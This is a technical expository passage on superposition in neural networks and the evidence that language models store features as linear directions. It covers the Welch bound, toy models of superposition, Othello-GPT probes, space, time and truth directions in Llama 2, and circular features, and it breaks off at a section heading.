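Training need not pick directions at random, and a careful arrangement can do better, but the Welch bound limits the improvement. Fickus and Mixon (2015) give a short proof in *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames*. It uses the $m \times m$ matrix of dot products between the $m$ unit vectors, including each vector with itself. Because the vectors have only $d$ dimensions, this matrix has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to $m$. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when $d$ of them equal $m/d$. So the squared entries add up to at least $m^2/d$.

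The diagonal of the table holds each vector's product with itself, which contributes $m$. None of the other $m(m-1)$ squared entries exceeds $\mu^2$. Hence

$$m + m(m-1)\mu^2 \ge \frac{m^2}{d}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}.$$

For three directions in a plane, the bound is $\mu \ge 0.5$, and the 120-degree arrangement from the earlier examples meets it exactly. A dictionary with eight entries per dimension has $m = 32{,}768$ when $d = 4{,}096$, which gives a bound of 0.0146. For the same number of random directions, the formula of Cai and colleagues gives a largest overlap of about 0.098, almost seven times the bound.

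Deliberate constructions can close much of this gap. One combines the 4,096 coordinate axes with 4,096 mutually perpendicular vectors whose coordinates are all $\pm 1/64$. Such vectors exist because 4,096 is a power of two. Each axis has a dot product of $\pm 1/64$ with each of these vectors, so no two of the 8,192 directions overlap by more than 0.016, compared with a Welch bound of 0.011. Mathematicians call two such sets mutually unbiased bases.

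Fickus and Mixon show that in real space no arrangement can meet the Welch bound once $m$ exceeds $d(d+1)/2$, which is about 8.4 million for $d = 4{,}096$. Beyond that point a slightly higher limit applies, the orthoplex bound, which *The core of a Grassmannian frame* (2022) gives as $1/\sqrt d$. According to *On the rigidity of geometric and spectral properties of Grassmannian frames* (2016), the largest overlap must also exceed this limit once $m$ exceeds $(d+2)(d-1)$, or about 16.8 million.

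These limits are weak for collections of billions, since the Welch bound never rises above $1/\sqrt d$ however many directions there are. A 2003 theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon, which Garg and colleagues use, is stronger there. For $\mu$ between $1/\sqrt m$ and $1/2$, it requires $d$ to be at least of order

$$\frac{\ln m}{\mu^2 \ln(1/\mu)}.$$

Random directions need $d$ of order $\ln m/\mu^2$, and no other arrangement can reduce this by more than a factor of order $\ln(1/\mu)$.

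### A toy model that learns to share dimensions

The existence of all this room doesn't mean that a network would use it. Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces superposition, using networks small enough to inspect completely. The network starts from a list of $m$ feature values, squeezes them into an activation with fewer dimensions, and then estimates the original values:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i a_i, \qquad \hat z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_i \cdot x + t_i).$$

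A sparse autoencoder works in reverse, starting from the activation. The toy network writes and reads each feature with the same vector $a_i$, so $b_i = a_i$. Training sets the directions $a_i$ and the offsets $t_i$.

The data are synthetic. Each $z_i$ is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues say the choice of a uniform distribution was arbitrary. Training minimises the average of

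$$\sum_i I_i\,(z_i - \hat z_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ costs. It stands in for the fact that some features help a real model much more than others.

The ReLU at the output is essential. For a version without it, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier analysis to get a loss of the form

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1 - \lVert a_i\rVert^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,(a_i \cdot a_j)^2.$$

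The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from overlap. Positive and negative overlaps of equal size add the same loss. Representing more than $d$ features never lowers the total loss in this version, so the network stores the $d$ most important ones and drops the others.

With the ReLU, consider an input on which only feature $i$ is active, with value 1. Its loss is

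$$I_i\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert a_i\rVert^2 + t_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i \cdot a_j + t_j)^2.$$

If the offsets are zero, negative overlaps drop out of the second sum. Two features can then point in opposite directions without increasing the loss, as long as they are never active together. Among inputs with at least one active feature, the share that meets this condition grows as features become rarer.

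### From two features to five

In their simplest experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network two dimensions and five features of different importance, and varied how sparse the features were. The last column of the table follows from the features being independent.

| Sparsity | What the network learns | Inputs with two or more active features |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features get perpendicular directions, and it drops the other three | 100% |
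| 80% | The four most important features form two opposite pairs, and it drops the fifth | 26% |
| 90% | All five features form a pentagon | 8% |

At 0% sparsity every feature is always present. An opposite pair would then transmit only the difference $z_1 - z_2$, so the ReLU would give the same output for large and small pairs of values with the same difference.

Shi and colleagues calculate when storing two features as an opposite pair in one dimension gives a lower error than keeping only one of them. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is independently present with probability $p$. The activation is $z_1 - z_2$, so a ReLU reads both features correctly unless they occur together. In that case the activation is zero and the network misses both, which gives an expected squared error of $2p^2$. If the network instead keeps one feature and always outputs zero for the other, the error is $p$.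 Outputting the dropped feature's average value lowers this to $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.2$ (80% sparsity), that is 0.16, compared with 0.08 for the opposite pair. The opposite pair has the lower of these two errors whenever $p$ is below one third.

The pentagon has a cost that opposite pairs avoid. Its directions lie 72 degrees apart, so each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two more distant features at 144 degrees. The overlaps are

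$$\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.309, \qquad \cos 144^\circ \approx -0.809.$$

When one feature is active, the ReLU sets the two readings of $-0.809$ to zero but leaves the two readings of $0.309$. A negative offset removes those too, but it also lowers the active feature's reading. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks set a slight negative offset and rescale the directions to compensate. The table shows the readings for an input on which feature 1 has value 1. In the last column, every direction has a squared length of 1.447, just enough to restore the active reading to 1.

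| Output for | Overlap with feature 1 | ReLU only | Offset −0.309 | Offset −0.447, longer directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.691 | 1 |
| Features 2 and 5 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 3 and 4 | −0.809 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total squared error | | 0.191 | 0.095 | 0 |

The zero in the corner holds only for a feature at full strength. If feature 1 has value 0.5, the corrected network outputs about 0.28, and if the value is below 0.309, it outputs 0. The correction gives clean outputs for strong features but shrinks or removes weak ones.

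The correction is still worth having. Assume that all five features are equally important and so rare that two never occur together. The pentagon's squared error, averaged over feature values between 0 and 1, is 0.064 with the ReLU alone and 0.032 with the correction in the last column. Two opposite pairs recover four features perfectly and miss the fifth completely, for an average error of 0.067, so without the correction the pentagon would hardly be better than dropping a feature.

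Interference can be much worse when two features are active. Suppose features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, both have value 1. Their directions add up to a vector of length 0.618 that points exactly along feature 2. With the ReLU alone, the network outputs 0.618 for feature 2, which is inactive, and only 0.191 for each of the two active features. The corrected version outputs only feature 2. A better decoder would not help much, because feature 2 alone with value 0.618 produces the same activation, and a preference for fewer active features selects this wrong explanation. At 90% sparsity, any particular pair is active together on only 1% of inputs, so this failure adds little to the average loss.

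The sign of an overlap matters here as much as its size. Reversing a direction flips the sign of its dot products with the other directions but leaves their size unchanged. Reversing two neighbouring directions of the pentagon turns it into a fan, with each direction 36 degrees from the next. The overlap bound $\mu$ is 0.809 for both arrangements, but in the fan the overlaps of 0.809 are positive, so the ReLU passes them and a single active feature produces strong false readings. $\mu$ alone is a poor measure of harm in a network with a ReLU read-out.

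### A few large overlaps or many small ones

Elhage and colleagues also trained larger toy models, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To describe the results they assigned each feature a fraction of a dimension. For directions of length 1 it is

$$D_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j (a_i \cdot a_j)^2},$$

where the sum includes $j = i$. A feature perpendicular to all others has $D_i = 1$. A member of an opposite pair has $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. In the pentagon, the squared overlaps with the other four features add up to 1.5, so $D_i = 1/2.5 = 2/5$, and five features at $2/5$ fill the two dimensions exactly.

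In the trained models these fractions clustered at a handful of values instead of spreading out. The clusters matched particular shapes:

| Fraction of a dimension | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron |
| 2/3 | Triangle |
| 1/2 | Opposite pair |
| 2/5 | Pentagon |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) |

Many of the larger arrangements consisted of small groups of features, with each group at right angles to the others. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle in a plane and a pair pointing in opposite directions perpendicular to that plane. Features in different groups don't interfere with each other, which lowers the risk that many small contributions add up to a large error.

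A direction in these toy models overlaps heavily with a few others and not at all with the rest, whereas a random direction in a wide layer overlaps slightly with nearly every other direction. A layer made of opposite pairs has $\mu = 1$, the largest possible value, so it violates bounded interference as defined at the start, even though its network recovers rare features almost perfectly. The toy models are therefore good evidence that a network can tolerate interference, but much weaker evidence that training will make every overlap small.

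The shapes may not appear in other networks. Elhage and colleagues suspect they are at least partly a quirk of the model they studied, and Shi and colleagues report that the geometry changes with the loss. Scherlis and colleagues' version, which has a quadratic objective, favours one large shared block in cases where the ReLU model forms small shapes.

The arrangement can also change abruptly. With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, Elhage and colleagues got a regular pentagon. As they made one feature rarer, the other four directions moved towards its direction. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the arrangement with the lowest loss switched from the distorted pentagon to two opposite pairs, with no direction for the rare feature.

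Training doesn't always find the better arrangement. Elhage and colleagues had to train each two-dimensional model several times and keep the run with the lowest loss, because gradient descent had trouble moving from one shape to another. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) partly explains this. A critical point is a setting of the weights where the slope of the loss is zero. The paper proves that if a polygon with $k$ corners is a critical point for $k$ features, a corresponding polygon with $k$ corners is also a critical point when the data contain more features. Training can therefore slow down or stop there while some features have no direction, so two networks trained on the same data may store different sets of features.

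### What the toy model takes for granted

The sum $x = \sum_i z_i a_i$ is part of the toy network's design. Training sets the directions, but it cannot store a feature along a curve or in any other nonlinear form. The experiment therefore cannot be evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. It tests what happens if the hypothesis is true and there are more features than dimensions.

The experimenters also choose the list of features, and the loss compares the network's output with that list entry by entry, so they know what the features are and can tell whether the network has represented each one. Nobody has such a list for a language model. A language model is trained to predict the next token, and a feature matters only as far as it helps with that. The importance weights stand in for this usefulness, and the experimenters choose their values.

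In the basic experiments the features are independent, which keeps harmful combinations rare. In language, related features often occur together, and when Elhage and colleagues made features correlated, the learned arrangements changed. The features in the basic experiments are also never negative. If feature 1 could take the value $-1$, it would produce the same activation as the feature in the opposite direction with value $+1$, and the ReLU would output the wrong feature even when only one was present. A language model that stores signed quantities, such as temperature, could not store them in opposite pairs.

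Elhage and colleagues studied computation as well as storage by training a small network to compute absolute values while its features were in superposition. But they say it is very unclear which of their results generalise to real networks.

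## Evidence that language models store features as single directions

The toy models store features linearly because their designers built them that way. Evidence that real language models do so must come from experiments on trained networks, and these experiments support claims of different strength. The weakest claim is that a probe can read a property from the activations. A stronger claim is that shifting the activations along a direction changes the model's output. The strongest is that the model relies on that direction in ordinary operation.

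### Word analogies

The oldest evidence comes from word vectors rather than activations. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king", minus "man" plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". We would expect this if a single direction stored gender, because the step from "man" to "woman" would then equal the step from "king" to "queen". For a question of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", the standard test computes $c - a + b$ and chooses the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result. Rogers, Drozd and Li report in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (2017) that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on the Google set, an early collection of such questions.

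The Google set is narrow, since questions about countries and their capitals make up more than half of its semantic part. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a broader set called BATS, with 99,200 questions about 40 relations. Their own GloVe vectors scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS. Results varied widely between relations. Another of their models, built from word counts, answered 77% of the questions about capitals and 71% of those about regular plurals, but only 3% of those about parts and wholes (such as car and engine) and none about animals and their shelters.

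Even the successes depend partly on a test rule that excludes the three words in the question as answers. When Rogers and colleagues dropped this rule on BATS, the method most often returned $c$, because adding the difference between $a$ and $b$ to $c$ usually moved the vector too little to reach another word. They also cite a 2016 finding by Linzen that, for plurals, choosing the nearest neighbour of $c$ gives 70% accuracy, which the arithmetic raised by only 10%.

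But a failed analogy doesn't show that the information is missing. Drozd and colleagues recovered some of the failed relations from word vectors with a method that learned from examples. These cases contradict the stricter claim that adding one fixed vector to any word's vector gives its partner's vector. Word vectors are also a poor stand-in for a language model's activations, because each word has the same vector in every sentence.

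### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the discs they enclose. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal next moves from lists of moves, without any pictures or descriptions of the board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), they reported that the model's activations contained the state of the board, but that only non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, could read it well. This looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

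In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same model, which has eight layers and 512 dimensions. Their probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of whether it was black or white.

| Method | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|
| Always guess the most common state of each tile | 62% |
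| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 62–75% |
| Non-linear probe for black, white or empty | 63–99% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 91–99.6% |

The change of labels matters because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let one coordinate be $+1$ if a disc is mine and $-1$ if it is yours, and let another be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. The disc is black at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and white at the other two points. This is the same-sign code from the earlier discussion of linearity, and no threshold on a single dot product can separate its two classes. Colour is therefore not linear here, even though both quantities that determine it are. The 75% ceiling fits this account. Slightly under half the tiles are empty on average over a full game, so a probe that found every empty tile and guessed the colour of the rest would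 score about 73%.

The result shows that a linear probe may fail only because the experimenter tested for the wrong property. It also illustrates the earlier problem that relabelling features can protect the hypothesis from refutation. Nanda and colleagues admit that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder". They imagine a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects, which would encode squared distance linearly but distance non-linearly.

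Evidence besides the probe's accuracy also supports the new labels in Othello-GPT. Some attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the model's representation, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the $N$ legal moves on the altered board with the model's top $N$ predictions. Over 1,000 test positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it. When they erased a disc instead, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

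Yet the model doesn't always need the board to choose a move. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Changing the model's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in this part of the game, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several parallel mechanisms. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) studied smaller versions of the model. A version with four layers used the board to choose its moves, but a version with one layer didn't, even though it made legal moves about 95% of the time and a linear probe could read the board from it.

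Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 moves and plays a game with exact rules, which gives experimenters a complete list of candidate features. Researchers have no such list for language models, so they have looked for properties whose true values they can get from other sources.

### Place and time in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and creative works through Meta's Llama 2 models. They recorded the activation at the last token of each name or headline and trained linear probes on these activations to predict latitude and longitude or a date. They then compared the linear probes with small neural networks, which can also decode non-linear representations. The table gives the results for the 70B model as $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the probe predicts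 on examples it was not trained on.

| Names | Linear probe | Neural network probe |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The neural networks were barely more accurate than the linear probes. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the model stores the values linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them. The second claim is safer, because a linear probe can also decode a value stored along a curve, as in the earlier example $(z, z^2)$. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) has since fitted curved features to the release dates in Llama 2 7B.

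Gurnee and Tegmark raise a more basic objection themselves. Suppose the model stores only which country a place is in, with a separate and roughly perpendicular direction $a_c$ of unit length for each country $c$. The read-out direction

$$b = \sum_c \text{latitude}_c \; a_c$$

would then give every place the average latitude of its country. It would place Lille and Marseille at the same latitude, but it would score well on a map of the world. The geography would come from the labels used to train the probe, since the model itself would store nothing but country membership.

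To test this, they left one country at a time out of the training data. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to a place's true position than its own prediction was, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the 70B model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. Probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence against the objection, since the model could have membership features for regions that cross borders. For dates, leaving out a whole century of historical figures raised the error much less, from 0.115 to 0.119.

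They also left out one type of thing at a time, such as natural landmarks, to see whether a direction learned from the other types still worked. For places in the world it mostly did, though the error rose from 0.113 to 0.147. For historical figures, the error stayed at 0.149 when an occupation was left out. For creative works, leaving out a type such as films or books raised the error from 0.159 to 0.271.

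The date direction transferred without loss between people of different occupations, but less well between kinds of creative work. The probe still put the works in roughly the right order, so most of the error came from a constant shift in the predicted dates.

This evidence doesn't show that the model uses the directions, so Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found one in Llama 2 7B whose value had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. They fixed this neuron at various values while the model completed sentences saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19", and the predicted decade changed in every case. This connects the probe's direction to a neuron that affects the model's predictions, although the experiment changed only that neuron and didn't move the activation along the direction itself.

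They themselves suspect that the model represents each place as a mixture of nearby reference points, at several scales, rather than with one direction for latitude and one for longitude. In that case the reference points would be the features, and a probe or a later layer would compute latitude from them.

### True and false statements

A direction for truth would be more useful to an auditor than one for latitude if it represented truth in every kind of sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested whether a direction does this, again in Llama 2, using simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words.

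Marks and Tegmark first looked for where the model stores information about whether a statement is true. They ran the model on a true statement, "The city of Toronto is in Canada", and copied single activations from that run into a run on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. The copies that changed the model's verdict came from the city's name, the end of the statement and its full stop, and the very end of the prompt. They trained their probes on activations from the end of the statement and its full stop.

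In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. These probes were not just detecting likely text, because probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some test sets of negated statements. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false.

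However, the direction that separated true from false statements sometimes changed with the wording:

- In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions. In the 70B model they shared one.
- For statements about cities and their negations, the two directions in the 13B model were opposite in early layers, roughly perpendicular at layer 12 and aligned in later layers.

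Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model also stores how closely two things are associated. Beijing and China are closely associated both in "Beijing is in China", which is true, and in "Beijing is not in China", which is false. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" may learn association instead of truth, and it would then give the wrong answer on sentences with "not". Training on both kinds of sentence made the probes more accurate on other data.

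Next they tried to change the model's verdicts by adding or subtracting a direction, and they compared two ways of finding it. Logistic regression, the usual method, finds the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. The difference in means subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. In the table, 0 means that the direction had no effect on verdicts about Spanish words, and 1 means that the 13B model confidently labeled false statements as true, or true statements as false.

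| Training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

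The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy did not predict which direction would change the model's behaviour. The distinction between a feature direction $a_i$ and a read-out direction $b_i$ explains how this can happen. Suppose truth has the direction $(1, 0)$ and another feature has the overlapping direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The read-out direction $(1, -0.75)$ returns the truth value exactly and ignores the other feature. But the shortest step along it that raises the reading by 1 is

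$$(0.64, -0.48) = (1, 0) - 0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8).$$

This step adds one unit of truth but also removes 0.6 units of the other feature, so a good probe can be a poor steering vector when features overlap. The gap between the methods was much smaller in the 70B model. When trained on cities, logistic regression directions scored 0.55 and 0.99, and difference-in-means directions scored 0.58 and 0.89.

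The last row of the table gives the strongest reason not to treat successful steering as proof of meaning. A direction learned from nonfactual text moved the model 70% of the way from "false" to "true", although probes trained on that text are bad at recognising truth. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements, which may explain this. Marks and Tegmark also point out that their uncontroversial statements can't be used to distinguish truth from a property such as "commonly believed", a difference that would matter a great deal to an auditor.

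### Word pairs and perpendicular concepts

In 2024, Park and colleagues applied the idea behind the word analogies to Llama 2 7B, in one of many experiments collected in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). They used pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", and tested whether the differences lie along a shared direction, whether that direction measures the concept, and whether adding it changes the concept in the output. They found directions for gender, translation between languages, plurals and other word forms, and the link between countries and capitals. They found none for the relation between parts and wholes, one of the relations that word vectors had also failed to capture.

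Their theory concerns the model's last step. There the model gives each word $y$ in its vocabulary a score, the dot product of the final activation $x$ with a vector $u_y$ for that word. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The total cancels when we compare two words:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = x \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}).$$

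The difference between the two word vectors is therefore, by construction, a read-out direction for the choice between the words. Whether the difference between the vectors for "actress" and "actor" gives the same direction is an empirical question.

The formula also leaves the angles between word vectors undetermined. Multiplying every final activation by an invertible matrix $A$ and every word vector by the inverse of $A$'s transpose can change these angles, but it preserves the dot products between activations and word vectors, and therefore the model's predictions. A right angle between "gender" and "French" might therefore result only from the choice of coordinates. Park and colleagues replaced the ordinary dot product with a "causal inner product", which links the direction that measures a concept to the direction that steers it. Under this inner product, concepts that can vary independently,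 such as gender and language, were nearly perpendicular.

Golechha and Nandi objected in 2024 that random concepts are also nearly perpendicular. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B, two random directions typically overlap by only $1/64$, so chance alone would produce a small overlap between two meaningful directions. Lee and colleagues add that, according to a follow-up by Golechha and others, whitening (rescaling vectors so that they spread equally in every direction) can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even when the concepts cannot vary independently.

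The objection removes the evidence that right angles reflect meaning, but not the evidence for the directions themselves. It doesn't count against bounded interference either, since small overlaps are just as useful to an autoencoder if they arise by chance. However, a sparse autoencoder uses the ordinary dot product, so near-perpendicularity under a specially chosen measure is weak evidence about how much interference the autoencoder will have.

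### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

All of these experiments started from a property that the researchers had chosen. Templeton and colleagues instead trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and then looked at what its latents responded to. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes that team's tests of the most famous latent, which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in indirect descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", and in images. The latent reached its strongest values only when the bridge was present, although similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks could activate it more weakly.

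Templeton's group then fixed the latent at ten times its highest normal value. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge, instead of answering that it was an AI without a body.

The experiment shows that setting the bridge feature to an extreme value changes the model's answers, but not that the model depends on the feature's direction at ordinary values. It therefore doesn't fully support Beckmann and Queloz's conclusion that the system "actively exploits" the feature to produce its output. At ten times the normal maximum, even a feature whose direction overlaps the bridge feature's by only 0.1 receives a stray reading as large as the bridge feature's own normal maximum, so other features could cause some of the odd behaviour. The bridge feature is also one of roughly 34 million latents, and we can't infer how the typical latent behaves from a good result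 for one well-chosen example.

### From decoding to normal use

Lee and colleagues propose a testable definition that separates whether a feature becomes linearly readable from whether later computation uses it. They propose testing the first with probes and the second with interventions. The results with truth and with the bridge are reasons to distinguish further among interventions, because adding a large vector may produce a state that never occurs in normal operation or may change several properties at once.

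| Experiment | Can a linear method read it? | Does changing it change the output? | Does the model normally use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word analogies | For some relations | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Othello-GPT, eight layers | Yes | Yes | Probably, though other mechanisms also choose moves |
| Othello-GPT, one layer | Yes | No | No |
| Place and time | Yes | Yes, through one related neuron | Likely for dates, unclear for places |
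| Truth | Yes, in larger models | Yes | Unclear, since related properties have similar effects |
| Word pairs | For most relations tested | Yes | At the final step only |
| Golden Gate Bridge | Yes | Yes, at extreme values | Not shown |

Two tests would give better evidence for the last column. One removes whatever lies along a direction from ordinary activations to see whether the related behaviour fails, and the other traces the weights that write and read the direction. Nanda and colleagues did some of this tracing in Othello-GPT. An attention head in the first layer passes information to later positions that a move has been played, so the vector it writes should point away from the probe's direction for "empty". On average, the best-matching heads had a cosine similarity of $-0.86$ with that direction, where $-1$ would mean exactly opposite. The probe had no access to these weights, so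 the agreement is hard to explain unless the network writes along something close to that direction.

### Why some properties become linear

Nanda and colleagues suggest that the efficiency argument given earlier, that the next layer can read a direction in one step, may explain their results. They leave a complete explanation to later work.

Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave a more formal account. According to Lee and colleagues, they showed that linear structure is favoured by training with the softmax and cross-entropy, a loss that penalises the model for giving the correct next word a low probability. The basic reason can be seen in the equation for "queen" and "king", where the final activation affects the choice between the two words only through a dot product. But the equation holds only for the activation that enters the softmax. Activations from earlier layers pass through further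 attention and MLP steps before the output, so the derivation doesn't require properties to be linear in those layers.

In experiments, probes and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end, as do those for political perspective in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Place and time become easier to read until about halfway through Llama 2 and then level off. Lee and colleagues also report a 2025 study by Agarwal and colleagues of hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. In a 28-layer model, both probing and steering worked best at the fifteenth layer. The theory therefore covers the layer where the evidence is weaker, and nobody has yet explained the stronger evidence from other layers. Recent probes, such as those that Kramár and colleagues built for Google's Gemini in 2026, often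 combine activations from several tokens, which also complicates the idea of a single location.

Training data may explain some of the differences between properties. Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as "the capital of" in two open models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B. They tested whether a single linear map could turn the subject's activation in a middle layer into the object's activation in the final layer:

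$$h_{\text{object}} = W h_{\text{subject}} + c.$$

Such maps tended to work when the training text often mentioned the subject and object together, as with countries and their capitals, and to fail for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. An earlier study by Hernandez and colleagues had found the same difference between these two relations, even though the models had learned both well.

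Allowing any matrix $W$ is a much looser requirement than a single direction. In the word analogies, $W$ leaves the subject's vector unchanged, and the relation only adds the fixed step $c$. A relation that fails the looser test therefore also fails the stricter one. The link with frequency is so far only a correlation, and Lee and colleagues list it among the open questions. If frequency is the cause, a model could answer questions about a rarely mentioned subject correctly without having a linear map for the relation, and a sparse dictionary would be least reliable for facts that rarely appear in the training data.

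## The view that features fill planes and curves

Most of the experiments so far looked for one direction per feature. That suits a property that is present or absent, or one that runs from low to high. It suits the days of the week less well, because they form a cycle in which Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. Several research groups argue that a language model can give such a property a plane, or a curve that bends through several dimensions. The activation is still a sum of a few parts,

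$$x = \sum_i A_i z_i,$$

but each $z_i$ is now a short list of $d_i$ numbers, and the $d_i$ columns of the matrix $A_i$ span the part of activation space that feature $i$ uses. When every $d_i$ is 1, this is the original hypothesis.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1. The table gives each day's position in the plane of the circle and its value when read along two different directions.

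| Day | Position | Reading along (1, 0) | Reading along (0.97, 0.22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.97 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | −0.22 | 0 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | −0.90 | −0.78 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.90 | −0.97 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.62 | 0.43 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same reading along (1, 0), and the days in each of two other pairs also match. Tilting the direction slightly gives each day a different reading, but it puts Sunday between Tuesday and Wednesday. The reading sometimes rises and sometimes falls from one day to the next, so no fixed step along this direction corresponds to moving forward one day.

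With both coordinates, moving to the next day is always a rotation by 51.4 degrees. A neuron in the next layer can also pick out any single day. For example, Wednesday has a projection of 1 onto its own direction and every other day has at most 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Wednesday from the rest.

### Features that cannot be split

Anyone can put two numbers side by side and call them a two-dimensional feature, so the idea needs a rule for when dimensions belong together. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, supply one. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two groups, $u$ and $v$, that satisfy either of these conditions:

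- **Separable:** $u$ and $v$ are statistically independent, so that $p(u,v) = p(u)\,p(v)$. The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- **Mixture:** the data fall into two sets that don't overlap, and one set needs fewer dimensions because $v$ is zero throughout it. An example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction.

A feature that satisfies neither condition is irreducible. Since real data rarely satisfy either one exactly, Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. Their separability index is the lowest mutual information between $u$ and $v$ over all rotations, where mutual information is the amount that knowing one reveals about the other. Their mixture index is

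$$M_\varepsilon = \max_{w,\,c}\; \Pr\!\left(|w \cdot z + c| < \varepsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot z + c)^2\big]}\right),$$

with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In two dimensions, this is the largest share of the points that fits inside a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should have high mutual information and a low mixture index.

For seven equally likely days on a perfect circle, the mutual information between the coordinates never falls below 1.95 bits. It would be zero if the coordinates were independent. The narrow band can contain at most two of the days, so the mixture index is 2/7, or about 0.29.

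However, seven unrelated features could get the same scores. If they all had a fixed strength and never occurred together, a network could store them at the corners of a heptagon, much as the toy network of Elhage and colleagues stored five features in a pentagon. The cloud of points would be identical to the one for the days of the week. Unlike these features, the days are in calendar order and a model might compute by moving around the circle, but neither index measures this. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and doesn't involve interventions.

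### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

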